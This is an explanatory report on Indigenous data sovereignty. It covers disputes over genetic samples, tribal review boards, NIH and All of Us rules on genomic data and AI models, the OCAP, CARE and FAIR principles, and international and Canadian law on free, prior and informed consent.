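Something very similar had already happened in Canada. In the early 1980s Richard Ward, a geneticist then at the University of British Columbia, collected 883 blood samples from the Nuu-chah-nulth, a group of First Nations on Vancouver Island, to study arthritis. He found no genetic explanation. He took the samples with him to posts in Utah and Oxford and used them to study ancient migration. The Nuu-chah-nulth got them back in 2004, after his death.

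In 1991 the population geneticist Luca Cavalli-Sforza and others proposed the Human Genome Diversity Project to collect DNA from hundreds of populations. Indigenous organisations objected that the scientists seemed keener to preserve their DNA than to help them survive, and critics called it the "vampire project". American organisers responded with a protocol that required consent from the group as well as from each donor. The project never obtained funding for its full plan, but in 2002 scientists made available more than 1,000 cell lines from about 50 populations, many of them from earlier collections. Ancestry software still uses the resulting data as a reference.

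Suspicion grew in 1995, when the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, obtained a patent on a virus-infected cell line grown from the blood of a Hagahai man in Papua New Guinea. The anthropologist who had worked with the Hagahai said that they knew about the patent and would share in any proceeds. NIH gave up the patent the following year after protests. Laboratories can grow such a cell line indefinitely without going back to the donor. Similarly, the owner of a trained AI model can copy and use it without going back to the people whose data went into it.

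### The Navajo moratorium and tribal review boards

In 2002, a committee of the Navajo Nation's council imposed a moratorium on genetic research within the Nation's jurisdiction until the Nation had its own rules. The moratorium does not stop Navajo citizens from giving samples elsewhere, such as in Phoenix. The committee acted a year before Martin told the Havasupai council about the samples, though accounts often connect the moratorium with the Havasupai case. The Navajo's reasons included fear of misuse and the lack of any Navajo policy on who would own or control samples and data. Many Navajo also consider blood and tissue sacred even after they leave the body. Navajo officials discussed replacing the moratorium with a research policy in 2017, but it was still in place in the early 2020s.

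Other health research continues on Navajo land if the Nation's Human Research Review Board approves it. Tribal boards resemble university ethics boards but ask different questions. Under federal rules, a university board weighs the risks to participants and should not count the possible long-range effects of applying the findings. If a researcher uses only samples that nobody on the team can trace to a living person, the rules do not treat the work as human subjects research, and the board may not review it. A migration study like the one that used Havasupai samples could go ahead on that basis.

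A tribal board can refuse a study because the findings might harm the tribe. It can also require that the tribe own the data and that researchers submit papers to the board before publication, as the Navajo board does. Some scientists worry that a board could block papers to hide findings that embarrass a tribal government. A tribe can reduce this risk by deciding in advance what the board may object to.

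A board's authority depends on where the research takes place and who takes part. Commenting on a draft genomic data policy, the National Congress of American Indians, which represents tribal governments, told NIH that a tribe's sovereign authority covers both research on its land and research involving its citizens (NCAI, 2013). The claim over land is easier to enforce. IRB Advisor's *NIH Reaches Out to Native Americans to Join All of Us Study* describes a tribe and its board as having jurisdiction when researchers recruit on tribal land. The claim over citizens would also apply to those in cities, and NIH and the tribes have clashed over research there.

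### All of Us and citizens who enrol without their tribe

NIH's All of Us Research Program aims to collect the DNA and health records of at least a million people in the United States. It opened national enrolment in 2018 and published a working group's advice on collaborating with tribes the same year (All of Us Research Program, 2018). Formal consultation with tribal governments began only in 2019.

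The programme accepted the tribes' authority over their land. It agreed not to recruit there without permission, and it even restricts posting brochures in zip codes that overlap tribal boundaries. But any eligible person can join as an individual, including someone who lives on a reservation and enrols online or at a centre elsewhere. The programme's guide for researchers, *Working with All of Us data shared by American Indian and Alaska Native participants*, explains that getting approval from every tribe was not feasible because some tribes have no review board and the programme lacks the resources to track each participant's tribe. The guide also cites a 2007 estimate that more than 67% of people who identify as American Indian or Alaska Native live in urban areas.

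The United South and Eastern Tribes Sovereignty Protection Fund, an inter-tribal organisation, responded to a draft of the All of Us programme's consultation report by objecting that the programme protected individual Native people but did not adequately protect tribal nations (USET SPF 2020). All of Us published the final report in March 2021 and gave Native participants until September to withdraw before it shared their data. It then delayed sharing after two federal tribal advisory committees asked it in 2022 to set up a better review process first.

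The next consultation took place in September 2023. According to the All of Us Research Program's *2023 Tribal Consultation Report*, no elected tribal leader attended the online session, and the programme received only two written responses, one of them from a tribe. That tribe saw an opportunity for its citizens to help shape precision medicine. USET SPF (2023) welcomed the ban on recruitment but called the consultation questions "inappropriate" because NIH had not dealt with the concerns about sovereignty that tribes had already raised. All of Us decided to go ahead and planned to release the data in late 2024.

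The summer 2026 version of the dataset covers 747,028 people, of whom 31,798 identify as American Indian or Alaska Native, according to Tang, Samarakoon and colleagues in *2025Q4R6 v9 Data Characterization Report*. The dataset includes genomic data for about 22,000 of this group. Not everyone in the group is a tribal citizen. The programme does not check enrolment, and its survey lists Aztec and Mayan as examples of American Indian identity alongside Blackfeet and Navajo.

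Researchers who use All of Us data must follow the policy *Respectful Research Involving American Indian and Alaska Native (AI/AN) Populations*. They must not try to work out which tribe or region a Native participant comes from, or use the data to decide tribal enrolment. Research that focuses on Native people may face extra audits, and the programme may report violations to NIH's Tribal Advisory Committee. All of Us releases a participant's stated tribe only with that tribe's approval.

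Withholding tribal affiliation protects a tribe from being named in a study, but the tribe then cannot easily find out how many of its citizens are in the data or what researchers are learning from them. All of Us says that future partnerships would let tribes "characterize and control their members' data", but it has not reported signing any.

The blood samples are at an earlier stage than the data. All of Us held more than 23,000 from Native participants by July 2025, according to Denny and Schully (2025) in *Accelerating Discovery Through Partnered Research Studies with All of Us*. It was preparing to let outside researchers, including companies, apply for samples, but planned to leave the Native samples out of the first round, pending comments from tribes and Native people in cities. The All of Us Research Program's *Biospecimen Access* (2025) policy requires reviewers to consider harm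 to groups and bans making immortal cell lines, which rules out a repeat of the Hagahai patent. NIH scheduled a consultation on the Native samples and on wider access to data for 17 August 2026 in Arizona, with written comments due a month later.

Tribes have made more progress on samples that NIH already holds from other research. NIH's *Tribal Consultation Report* (2025) describes a consultation that began in October 2024, after which the agency agreed that tribes may ask for such samples back even when they no longer carry names. In September 2025, the agency said that a tribe can take the samples itself, send them to another institution, leave them with NIH on agreed terms, or have NIH dispose of them in a culturally appropriate way (NIH, 2025). These options depend on funding and apply only to samples held by NIH or on its behalf. They do not cover genetic data that scientists have already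 extracted.

### Why removing names does not remove group harm

Researchers usually protect donors by removing names, addresses and other identifying details. DNA can still reveal the group a donor comes from, because some variants (differences in the DNA sequence) are more common in some peoples than in others.

Suppose that each of 30 independently inherited genetic variants occurs in 60% of one people and 20% of everyone else in a database, and that an unnamed sample contains 18 of them.

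1. Each variant that is present is three times as likely if the donor belongs to that people (60% against 20%).
2. Each variant that is absent is half as likely (40% against 80%).
3. Multiplying 3 by itself 18 times and halving the result 12 times gives about 95,000. The whole pattern is therefore about 95,000 times as likely if the donor belongs to that people.
4. If only one person in 1,000 in the database belongs to it, the odds are still about 95 to 1 that this donor does, or roughly 99%.

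Real differences between neighbouring tribes are often much smaller, but a genome has millions of variants to compare. The calculation needs reference samples from the people in question or a closely related one, which is one reason older collections still matter. The calculation cannot establish tribal citizenship, because each tribe sets its own citizenship rules.

A study can harm a group without anyone doing this calculation. For example, a paper might report that 30% of a named tribe carry a variant linked to schizophrenia, based on blood from 200 of its 650 members. Even if the paper identifies no donor, anyone who reads it can suspect that any of the other 450 carry the variant, though they never had the chance to refuse.

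All of Us bans both re-identification and stigmatising research, but it relies on researchers to keep their promises and on audits to catch those who don't. NIH's wider policy is less clear. In a December 2025 draft, NIH (2025) proposed controlled access for individual genomic data, which means researchers would have to apply before seeing it. The draft lists group harm among the reasons for restricting other kinds of data. Yet it also suggests that summary results, such as how common a variant is in a group, typically need no such control, even though these are the figures in the imaginary schizophrenia paper.

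### Genomic data in AI models

The All of Us Research Program promotes its 2026 dataset of more than 535,000 whole genomes partly as material for AI. Its *Our Largest Genomic Dataset* also lists drug discovery and better prediction of disease among the uses.

A developer can train a model to predict disease by pairing each person's medical record with the number of copies they have of each genetic variant (0, 1 or 2). Generative models are trained on the DNA sequence itself. The developer hides part of a sequence, has the model predict the missing letters, and adjusts the model when it is wrong. After enough examples, the model can produce realistic new sequences. Both kinds of model retain patterns from the donors' DNA.

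*Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications*, a notice NIH issued in March 2025, applies to human genomic data in NIH's controlled-access databases. Researchers may not enter such data into public AI tools. They may train a generative model on it if NIH has approved that use, but they may share the model only with collaborators who also have approval, and they may not keep the model after the project closes. The notice is not entirely consistent, because one sentence lists training itself among the activities that may break the rules.

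NIH classes a trained model and its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, as "Data Derivatives", which researchers must destroy when they finish. The tribal contract clause that Leeds and colleagues drafted also requires vendors to destroy derivatives, but it leaves room to argue that a trained model is not a derivative. A tribe could close that gap by using NIH's definition.

However, NIH wrote the rules to stop models leaking memorised data about individuals, as it explained in its *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025). NIH described the ban on sharing models as a temporary pause and asked which privacy techniques might allow it to relax the rules. Those techniques would not deal with group harm, because a model that never reproduces anybody's DNA could still have learned that members of one people tend to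 carry a particular variant. NIH also decides whether to approve a project, even if the donors' tribe objects.

NIH goes somewhat further in its terms for developers who build software and databases with controlled-access data. *Update to Standard Language for Developer Terms of Access* (2026) requires them to comply with applicable tribal law and bars them from trying to identify the groups that supplied the data. If they discover a significant risk of harm to a group, they must tell NIH within 24 hours. The word "applicable" leaves open the hardest question, which is where tribal law applies, and a developer in Boston can argue that no tribe's law applies there. But NIH can cut off access without going to court, a quicker remedy than any tribe has under *Montana*.

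### The Native BioData Consortium

Some Indigenous scientists would rather keep samples and data under Indigenous control from the start. In 2018 a group of them founded the Native BioData Consortium, a non-profit with a biobank on the Cheyenne River Sioux reservation in South Dakota. It stores samples and data for tribes, which keep ownership and decide who may use them, for what purposes and on what terms.

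Keeping the material on a reservation also strengthens a tribe's legal position. A researcher who signs an access agreement with a tribe has entered the kind of consensual relationship that *Montana* recognises, and the tribe can refuse further access if the researcher breaks the agreement. The Havasupai, by contrast, had to ask the institutions holding their blood to return it.

Krystal Tsosie, a Navajo geneticist and one of the consortium's founders, has proposed combining this approach with federated learning, a method of training AI without gathering the data in one place. A researcher sends a copy of the model to each biobank, which trains it on its own computers and sends back only the changes to the model's numbers. The researcher averages these changes into a shared model and repeats the process. The DNA data stays at the biobanks, but the changes can still reveal something about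 it, and the shared model still contains information about the group. A tribe would therefore need both control over the computers and an agreement on what happens to the finished model.

### Whether exclusion makes medicine worse for Indigenous patients

The main argument against restricting genomic data is that restrictions could harm the people they are meant to protect. Most large genetic studies have relied heavily on people of European descent, and risk scores built from those studies usually predict less well for others. The scores often rely on markers that tend to be inherited along with the variants that cause disease, and in a population with a different history, the two may not occur together as often. Missing data also makes rare diseases harder to diagnose. Doctors usually rule out a variant as the cause if many healthy people carry it, but they can't do this when the database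 contains almost nobody from the patient's people.

All of Us makes a version of this argument. Its guide for researchers notes that surveys often include too few Native people to give statistically significant results. It also cites a study of its participants' genetic data that led to new advice on chemotherapy doses for some cancer patients. A citizen who lives in Chicago may well want to contribute to such research, and a tribal veto would take that choice away.

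But more Native data would not automatically fix the problem. All of Us warns researchers not to generalise from its Native participants to tribes, because early comparisons with data from people on tribal land found substantial differences in health care, income and other characteristics. Recruiting more city residents would do little to make the data more representative of tribes. Tribes would have to take part, and many are unlikely to do so without control over the results.

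Better genetic data may also help less than its supporters expect with the illnesses that worry tribes most. The Havasupai asked for help with diabetes, but the researchers concluded within about two years that genes did not explain its rapid spread. Their later work on the samples did not address diabetes.

Indigenous nations can control genetic data and still take part in research. In Canada, the Silent Genomes project has been building a reference library of genetic variation with Indigenous oversight, so that doctors can diagnose Indigenous children more accurately. Better diagnosis is a good reason to collect more data from Indigenous people, but it does not show that researchers need to collect it without their nations' agreement.

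## The rules Indigenous bodies wrote for data, from OCAP in 1998 to CARE

First Nations in Canada began writing their own rules for research in 1998 with the OCAP principles (ownership, control, access and possession), before the Nuu-chah-nulth recovered their blood samples in 2004. In 2018, Indigenous researchers and their allies from several countries drafted the CARE principles, which cover Indigenous data anywhere in the world. Neither set is law, so their effect depends largely on whether archives, universities and companies choose to follow them.

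### OCAP and why possession matters

OCAP began in a committee that oversaw a national health survey of First Nations and Inuit. According to the First Nations Information Governance Centre's *Ownership, Control, Access and Possession (OCAP™)* (2014), committee member Cathryn George came up with "OCA" at a brainstorming session. The name echoed the Oka crisis of 1990, an armed standoff over Mohawk land in Quebec. The committee soon added the P, for possession.

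Ownership means that a community owns information about itself collectively, much as a person owns her personal information. Control means that First Nations decide how others collect, use, disclose and eventually destroy that information. Access means that they can see data about themselves wherever it is and decide who else may see it. Possession concerns who actually holds the data. Each First Nation interprets the four principles for itself, but the Centre insists that none of them holds without the others.

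The committee added possession because First Nations have little control over data that somebody else holds, especially a government. In 2001, for example, Health Canada, the federal health department, started giving its records of First Nations patients' prescriptions to Brogan, a consulting firm that offered them for sale to drug companies. Health Canada removed the patients' names but left in the details that identified their communities. It didn't tell First Nations until 2007, after it had agreed to give Brogan five more years of access.

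Health Canada argued that Brogan could have got the data anyway. Canada's Access to Information Act lets people request federal records, and officials believed they would have had to release the prescription data once the names were removed. The Act protects information that another government supplies in confidence, but in 2014 it recognised only six self-governing First Nations as governments for this purpose, plus those taking part in an education scheme in British Columbia. A broader definition would not have helped much here, because the prescription data came from pharmacists.

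A First Nation can have possession of its data without running its own servers. The Chiefs of Ontario, who represent First Nations in that province, chose a private research institute called ICES to hold health data for them, partly because Ontario's freedom-of-information law does not apply to it. Their agreement covers any dataset ICES holds that can identify a First Nation, its members or the residents of a reserve, even if the province owns the data. ICES must guard information that identifies a community as strictly as information that identifies a patient. That clause addresses the group harm that removing names from genetic data does not prevent, and a tribe could copy it into a contract with an AI company.

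OCAP also covers more than health records. The First Nations Information Governance Centre (2022) counts information about First Nations people and lands as First Nations data, along with anything that comes from First Nations, including languages, songs and dances.

OCAP's weakness is that it binds only those who have agreed to it. Canada's three main research funders mention it in their joint ethics policy, but tell researchers to check that OCAP is consistent with their universities' rules. The First Nations Information Governance Centre regards this as governments and academics regulating themselves. First Nations have had more success with contracts that a court can enforce, like the one with ICES.

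### FAIR and the origins of CARE

While First Nations were trying to limit how outsiders used their data, many scientists were trying to share more of their own. In 2016 a group of them published the FAIR principles, under which research data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. A FAIR dataset needs a permanent identifier, good metadata (information that describes the data), a standard way to retrieve it, a format other software can read, and a clear licence. One aim is for computers to find and use data with little human help, so FAIR datasets are also convenient for training AI.

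FAIR data does not have to be open to everyone. Brown, West and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data Findability, Governance, and Community Engagement for Māori Research Data Sovereignty* that data meets the standard if the conditions of access are clear, even if they are strict. Yet Siri, Storm Mienna and Axelsson (2026) warn in *Collective interests, health research ethics and data governance for Indigenous Sámi populations* that the FAIR principles may violate Indigenous peoples' rights, since self-determination includes the power to limit reuse.

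Brown and colleagues are right about the text of FAIR, but the warning fits how institutions often behave. *Using Indigenous Standards to Implement the CARE Principles* (Carroll, Garba and colleagues, 2022) reports that journal editors have asked researchers to put data in federal databases even when the researchers' agreement with a tribe ruled out sharing. Some editors apparently did not know or did not care that NIH policy allows exceptions for tribal law.

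The CARE principles came out of a workshop in Gaborone, Botswana, on 8 November 2018, led by Stephanie Russo Carroll of the University of Arizona and Maui Hudson of the University of Waikato in New Zealand. The participants compared OCAP and other Indigenous frameworks with FAIR and other mainstream standards. They found that the mainstream standards described the qualities of good data, while the Indigenous ones also dealt with the people the data concerned and the purposes it served. They thought FAIR covered the data well enough, so they wrote principles about people and purpose to complement it. An international group of Indigenous data researchers published the principles in September 2019. *The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* (Carroll, Garba and colleagues, 2020) gives the first formal account.

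The Global Indigenous Data Alliance's page *CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* criticizes FAIR and similar standards for "ignoring power differentials and historical contexts", but it also urges people to "be FAIR and CARE". The drafters wanted Indigenous peoples to get more use out of data, including data that others hold about them, so a general ban on sharing would not have served that purpose.

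### What CARE requires of a developer

CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Each has three sub-principles. None of the twelve mentions AI, but most have fairly plain consequences for someone building a dataset or model.

| Principle | Main content | What a developer would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Collective benefit | Indigenous peoples benefit from data about them and share fairly in any value that others create from it | Agree on a benefit that the people want, such as a tool, income or usable data |
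| Authority to control | Peoples and individuals both have a right to free, prior and informed consent, and peoples decide how data represents them | Obtain consent from the people's governing body as well as from individuals, before training |
| Responsibility | Those who use the data show openly how it supports the people's self-determination, and help build local skills | Publish evidence of the benefits, train local staff and pay for work in the people's language |
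| Ethics | The people concerned judge benefits and harms, including those of future uses | Let them assess the model before release, and record each item's origin, purpose and restrictions |

The CARE principles are broad enough that a vendor could profess all four while extracting data as before. An AI company might describe a free chatbot as a collective benefit to a people whose stories it had copied without asking. The wording offers some protection. Carroll and colleagues hold that data governance must meet all four principles, so a benefit cannot make up for missing consent. The company must also publish evidence, and it cannot be the judge of the harms. But CARE assigns no one to check compliance, and a company that publishes nothing loses only its reputation among people who were paying attention.

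### A FAIR archive as training data

Suppose a public archive holds 400 interviews a historian recorded in 1982 with members of one tribal nation. The interviews cover fishing grounds, relatives and school, and about 30 describe ceremonies. Every speaker signed a release. Each interview has a permanent identifier, detailed subject headings, a transcript in a standard format and a licence that permits any use, so the archive meets the FAIR standard. A company now proposes to train a general-purpose language model on the transcripts.

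On collective benefit, the company offers the tribe's schools a free subscription. That might be worth having, but the tribe may care more about a searchable map of the old fishing grounds for its fisheries department. The two sides could probably settle this by bargaining.

FAIR and CARE differ most on authority to control. The licence permits the training, but nobody in 1982 could have given informed consent to training a language model, and nobody asked the tribe. Under CARE, the company must first get the agreement of the tribe's government and, where possible, of the speakers or their families. They might well allow the interviews about fishing to be used but refuse the ones about ceremonies.

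Responsibility is harder to meet because it continues after training ends. The company would have to show how its use of the interviews supports the tribe's self-determination, but it could hardly trace any effect to 400 transcripts mixed into billions of other documents. A small transcription model built for the tribe would be much easier to account for.

The ethics principle also applies. The model might reveal the location of a sacred site or produce a convincing but false ceremony. If the historian asked mostly about drinking and poverty, the transcripts would portray the tribe mainly through its problems, which CARE specifically warns against. Members of the tribe would have to judge these risks, and the archive would have to replace "any use" with the restrictions they chose.

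FAIR therefore allows the company to use all 400 interviews, whereas CARE requires it to negotiate benefits and wait for the tribe's consent, and would probably rule out use of the ceremonies permanently. The FAIR catalogue is still valuable to the tribe because without subject headings, someone would have to listen to every tape to find those 30 interviews.

### Labels, maturity models and repository policies

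The archive could record the tribe's restrictions with a system from Local Contexts, an organisation that helps Indigenous communities attach their own terms to cultural material and data. A community writes Labels in the metadata to tell users, for example, that a song is for a particular season or that nobody may use it commercially. A museum or researcher can add a Notice to the metadata to alert users to Indigenous interests in the material before the community has written any Labels.

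The Smithsonian Institution, which runs the US national museums, defined a category of sensitive digital material in December 2019, shortly before a planned move to open access. The category included items that a community keeps to certain clans or that could cause offence if exploited commercially. Carroll and colleagues described plans to add notices based on CARE to the Smithsonian's catalogue.

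According to the Indigenous Land & Data Stewards Lab's *Recently published guidance on implementing the CARE Principles*, a Label is meant to persist through every stage of the data's life. But it persists only if everyone who copies the data also copies the Label. Programs that scrape the web for AI training text commonly keep the words on a page and discard much of what surrounds them. Even if the Label survives, the software doesn't have to follow it.

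A Label can still be useful afterwards, as evidence that the developer had notice of the community's terms. Communities sometimes try to have copies deleted. The Algonquian Dictionaries Project, which publishes dictionaries of related Indigenous languages, bans unauthorised data mining and once demanded that AI repositories delete data taken from it, according to Azin, Caudill and colleagues (2026), in *IKTRACE*. The project had to discover the copying first, which is difficult when a company keeps its training data secret.

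Repositories can do more because they control access to the data. They can refuse a dataset without a record of consent, or require users to apply to a tribe before downloading data. *Earth Science Data Repositories* (O'Brien, Duerr and colleagues, 2024) defines and ranks steps that environmental repositories can take to follow CARE. The main limitation is that funders usually pay repositories to preserve data, not to plan or collect it, so a community may get its first say over older material only after it has been archived.

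An institution can also use a CARE maturity model to assess its progress in applying the principles and decide what to do next. This is helpful for a well-intentioned university, but the model would be a weak check on an AI vendor unless someone outside the company did the assessment.

### How often researchers follow the principles

The best figures on uptake come from health research. In *Indigenous data governance approaches applied in research using routinely collected health data*, Engstrom, Lobo and colleagues (2024) searched five databases for studies from 2013 to 2022 that relied on existing patient records and in which at least 90% of the people were Indigenous. They found 85, from Australia, the United States, Canada and New Zealand. All of them reused data collected for other purposes, as much AI training does.

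| What the study described | Studies (of 85) |
|---|---|
| Ethics approval | 79 (93%) |
| Involvement of Indigenous people in the research | 65 (77%) |
| Data sovereignty | 35 (41%) |
| How the researchers handled consent | 28 (33%) |
| Indigenous guiding principles | 18 (21%) |

The 41% figure for data sovereignty is too high because Engstrom and colleagues included 18 studies that described a state health service keeping control of the data, which is nearly the opposite of Indigenous data sovereignty. Only 15 studies, or 18%, described control by Indigenous peoples or communities. Of the 28 studies that explained how they handled consent, 15 had a waiver, so the researchers did not have to ask the patients.

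The review measured what researchers wrote, so it may have missed some who followed principles without mentioning them. Many of the studies also predate CARE. The share of studies that included information about control of and access to data rose from 10% in 2013 to 2015 to 63% in 2020 to 2022. The reviewers attribute this to journals increasingly requiring a statement on data availability. If so, the increase may be due more to editors who could reject papers than to principles that carried no sanction.

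The evidence is thinner elsewhere. *Operationalizing the CARE and FAIR Principles for Indigenous data futures* (2021) observed that many datasets were moving towards FAIR without any active steps towards CARE. *The case for decolonizing data sources in indigenous evaluation and research* (2026) reports that some university ethics boards still do not consider CARE. Neither paper gives a count. Guidance is plentiful, as more than half of the articles reviewed in *A systematic review of responsible stewardship of research and health data* set out a framework or guidelines.

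A basic obstacle is that institutions often don't know what data they hold. Brown and colleagues write that New Zealand's universities have no internal means of tracking research data about Māori and so cannot tell how much of it exists. That claim may be too sweeping, since their paper is conceptual and they did not survey the universities. But they reason soundly that Māori cannot govern data that neither they nor the university can find. Māori would therefore benefit from FAIR's first principle, that data should be findable.

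Azin and colleagues have tried to automate part of the search. They worked with Inuit partners to list nine kinds of Indigenous knowledge, such as food systems and governance, then ran software over 417 publicly available documents on the Canadian Arctic, about 31,000 pages. One program picked out names of peoples, organisations and places. An expert reviewed a fifth of its results and accepted 95% of those. Another program looked for sentences with related meanings. Three experts checked 105 of its matches and judged 65% to be in the right category, though they thought 78% would be useful to communities.

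These figures measure how often the software was right about what it flagged, but not how much it missed. The reviewers were researchers who work closely with Indigenous communities, and the communities have not yet checked the results. The team also found cases where a language model had invented or misattributed connections. The work does not measure whether anybody follows CARE. The software could help a people find out where its knowledge has ended up, but a developer could also use it to find Indigenous knowledge to copy.

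The project also shows how easily provenance gets lost. To reduce noise, the team removed the acknowledgements from each document before the analysis, though researchers often use that section to thank the elders and communities who taught them. The expert reviewers later advised the team to recognise explicitly how much communities had contributed to the documents. A commercial scraper is unlikely to keep this information if even a project devoted to Indigenous data sovereignty can drop it while cleaning its files.

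### Community standards before CARE

By 2025 CARE's popularity had created a new problem, because institutions could adopt it and overlook the rules of the particular people they were working with. *CARE Directs Us Home*, a 2025 statement from the Global Indigenous Data Alliance, calls CARE a minimum standard and gives priority to a people's own rules where they exist. An institution working with First Nations data should start with OCAP, and one working with the Karuk Tribe in California should start with the tribe's research policy. Communities without their own rules can use CARE to draft some. The statement applies to old data as well as new.

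This order of priority partly answers another objection, that CARE does not settle who speaks for a people. The principles refer to "Indigenous Peoples, nations, or communities" as if these would always agree. Carroll and colleagues note in their 2022 paper that about 78% of people in the United States who identify as American Indian or Alaska Native live off tribal lands, and concede that it is unclear how tribes will govern data collected off those lands. Some peoples have no federally recognised government. If a tribal council approved the interviews for training and an unrecognised community descended from the same speakers objected, the company could not use CARE to decide whom to follow.

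The Alliance replies that local rules make an institution accountable to specific rights-holders. It makes sense for the Karuk, rather than an international network, to decide who represents them. This approach works well for a people with a government and a published policy, but it does little for a community whose standing is in dispute. A company could exploit the dispute by dealing with whichever group was willing to sign.

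Putting local rules first also makes compliance much more expensive. Carroll and colleagues count more than 5,000 distinct Indigenous cultures, and a company that copies a large part of the web will have material from many of them and could not consult them all. Developers may conclude that the standard is unworkable, while its supporters can reply that the company chose to copy that much.

### Sill's case for using the principles in law

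*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) cites the philosopher Brent Mittelstadt's argument that principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI. On this view, medical ethics works better because doctors share aims, owe duties to their patients and are held accountable when they fail. AI developers have little of this. CARE is open to the same criticism unless some institution enforces it. Tribes have begun to do so by writing similar requirements into their research codes, which have the force of law within their jurisdiction.

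Sill (2026), in *Indigenous Data Sovereignty*, argues that American law recognises tribes' authority, but agencies, researchers, platforms and cloud companies control the data in practice. He calls the legal assumption behind this gap *datum nullius*, after *terra nullius*, the doctrine that inhabited land belonged to nobody and was free for colonists to take. In his view, legal rules make Indigenous knowledge available in much the same way, despite a people's claim to govern it.

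He would close the gap with tribal law, enforceable agreements, and reviewable data-governance procedures. He values technical controls only as a means of carrying out legal duties. He treats OCAP and CARE as evidence of Indigenous norms, which can guide courts and agencies when they interpret rules, draft contracts or choose remedies.

CARE could help a tribe in a contract dispute, because American courts often read a commercial agreement in light of the customs of the trade. If a vendor promised to handle a tribe's data "responsibly" and then trained a model on it without asking, the tribe could cite CARE to show what both sides should have understood by that word. Government agencies would also find it harder to plead ignorance. The First Nations Information Governance Centre wrote that the officials who gave prescription data to Brogan had no idea that First Nations would care about its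 commercial use. Officials who did the same today would have a weaker excuse, because researchers and governments have discussed these principles for years.

But evidence of a norm helps only someone who already has a legal claim. The company that scraped the 400 interviews made no promise to the tribe, and a judge who accepted CARE as a true account of Indigenous norms would still need a reason to apply them to that company. Sill's argument is therefore stronger against agencies, universities and vendors that already have legal duties to a tribe than against a developer that has never dealt with one.

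## International law and the law of other countries, from 2007

The CARE principles can guide a judge only where an AI company already owes an Indigenous people a legal duty. International law might impose such a duty. Its fullest statement of Indigenous rights is the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly adopted in September 2007 by 144 votes to four. Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States voted against it, but all four had endorsed it by the end of 2010.

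### The Declaration and free, prior and informed consent

Three of the Declaration's 46 articles bear most directly on AI:

- Article 19 requires a state to consult Indigenous peoples through their own representative institutions, "in order to obtain" their consent, before it adopts laws or administrative measures that may affect them.
- Article 31 gives Indigenous peoples the right to control and protect their cultural heritage and traditional knowledge, including medicines, genetic resources and oral traditions, and the intellectual property in them.
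- Article 32 requires a state to consult them, again to obtain consent, before it approves a project that affects their lands or resources. A data centre would be such a project.

The list in Article 31 of the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples covers much of what developers copy, such as an elder's recorded story or a database of plant remedies, though it does not mention data. Under Article 11, states should provide redress for cultural and intellectual property that outsiders took without consent.

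Free, prior and informed consent has a fairly settled meaning. Consent is free if nobody coerces or bribes the people concerned. It is prior if they decide before the activity begins, with enough time to deliberate in their own way, and informed if they know the activity's purpose, scale and risks, and who will profit. The people decide collectively and can refuse or attach conditions. A developer who has already scraped an archive cannot obtain prior consent, and one building a general-purpose model cannot list everything customers will do with it.

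A UN Human Rights Council document extends consent beyond mines and dams, to which governments often limit it, to other state and industry activities that affect Indigenous peoples' land and culture, and to legislation.

Lawyers disagree over whether the Declaration gives Indigenous peoples a veto. Article 10 forbids relocating a people without its consent, which shows that the drafters could write an explicit veto. Articles 19 and 32 only require states to consult "in order to obtain" consent, which many governments read as a duty to try. When the United States endorsed the Declaration in 2010, it said it understood consent to mean meaningful consultation with tribal leaders, but not necessarily their agreement. Many Indigenous organisations reply that a state is not seeking consent if it can ignore the outcome of the consultation.

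The Declaration does not bind states by itself because it is a General Assembly resolution, not a treaty. The Assembly proclaimed it "a standard of achievement to be pursued in a spirit of partnership". Courts can use it to interpret other law, and some of its articles restate duties that states already have under human rights treaties. But it is addressed mainly to states, so it affects an AI company only if a government turns it into domestic law.

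### Canada and British Columbia

In Canada, British Columbia did so first, with its Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples Act of 2019, which requires the province to make its laws consistent with the Declaration. Parliament passed a similar federal Act in 2021. For several years it was unclear whether these Acts gave Indigenous peoples rights they could enforce or only committed governments to a long programme of reform.

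In February 2024, the Supreme Court of Canada wrote that the federal Act had incorporated the Declaration into Canadian law. A year later, the Federal Court applied the Declaration in a case about a nuclear waste site at Chalk River, Ontario. The nuclear regulator had approved the site after declining to consider the Declaration, and the Kebaowek First Nation sued. The judge held that the regulator should have read its duty to consult in light of the Declaration. She said this required a more demanding process that took account of Kebaowek law and aimed at agreement, but did not give the First Nation a veto. Canadian Nuclear Laboratories, which runs the site, appealed.

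The British Columbia Court of Appeal went further in December 2025, in a case that the Gitxaała Nation and the Ehattesaht First Nation brought over mining claims. The province let anyone with an inexpensive certificate register a claim online on First Nations' territory, without telling the nation concerned. A trial judge had ruled in 2023 that the province had a constitutional duty to consult before granting claims, but that the provincial Act did not make the Declaration enforceable. The appeal court held, by two to one, that the Act gave the Declaration immediate legal effect, and declared the claims system inconsistent with Article 32.

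The nations had a government decision to challenge because the province ran the mining website and granted the claims. A developer can scrape an archive from a distant computer, much as a prospector can register a claim from one, but the developer needs no permit. The ruling is more useful against governments that hand over data themselves. If Health Canada gave a company First Nations' prescription records today, as it did with Brogan, that would be an administrative measure of the kind Article 19 covers. A copyright exception for AI training would be a legislative measure, which Article 19 also covers.

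### The WIPO treaty on genetic resources and traditional knowledge

States have also tried to write narrower, binding rules. In May 2024 the members of the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a UN agency, adopted the Treaty on Intellectual Property, Genetic Resources and Associated Traditional Knowledge. Colombia started the process in 1999, according to JD Supra, and negotiations took more than two decades.

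The treaty requires patent applicants whose invention is based on a genetic resource, such as a plant, to name the resource's country of origin. If the invention is based on traditional knowledge about the resource, the applicant must name the Indigenous people or local community that provided it. Applicants who do not know the country or the provider must instead give the source they used, and if they do not know that, they must say so. Patent offices do not have to check this information.

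Disclosure could help a people discover that a company is patenting their remedy and challenge the patent. It does not require the company to obtain consent or share its profits. The penalties are weak, because a country may not cancel a patent solely for missing information unless the applicant intended to deceive.

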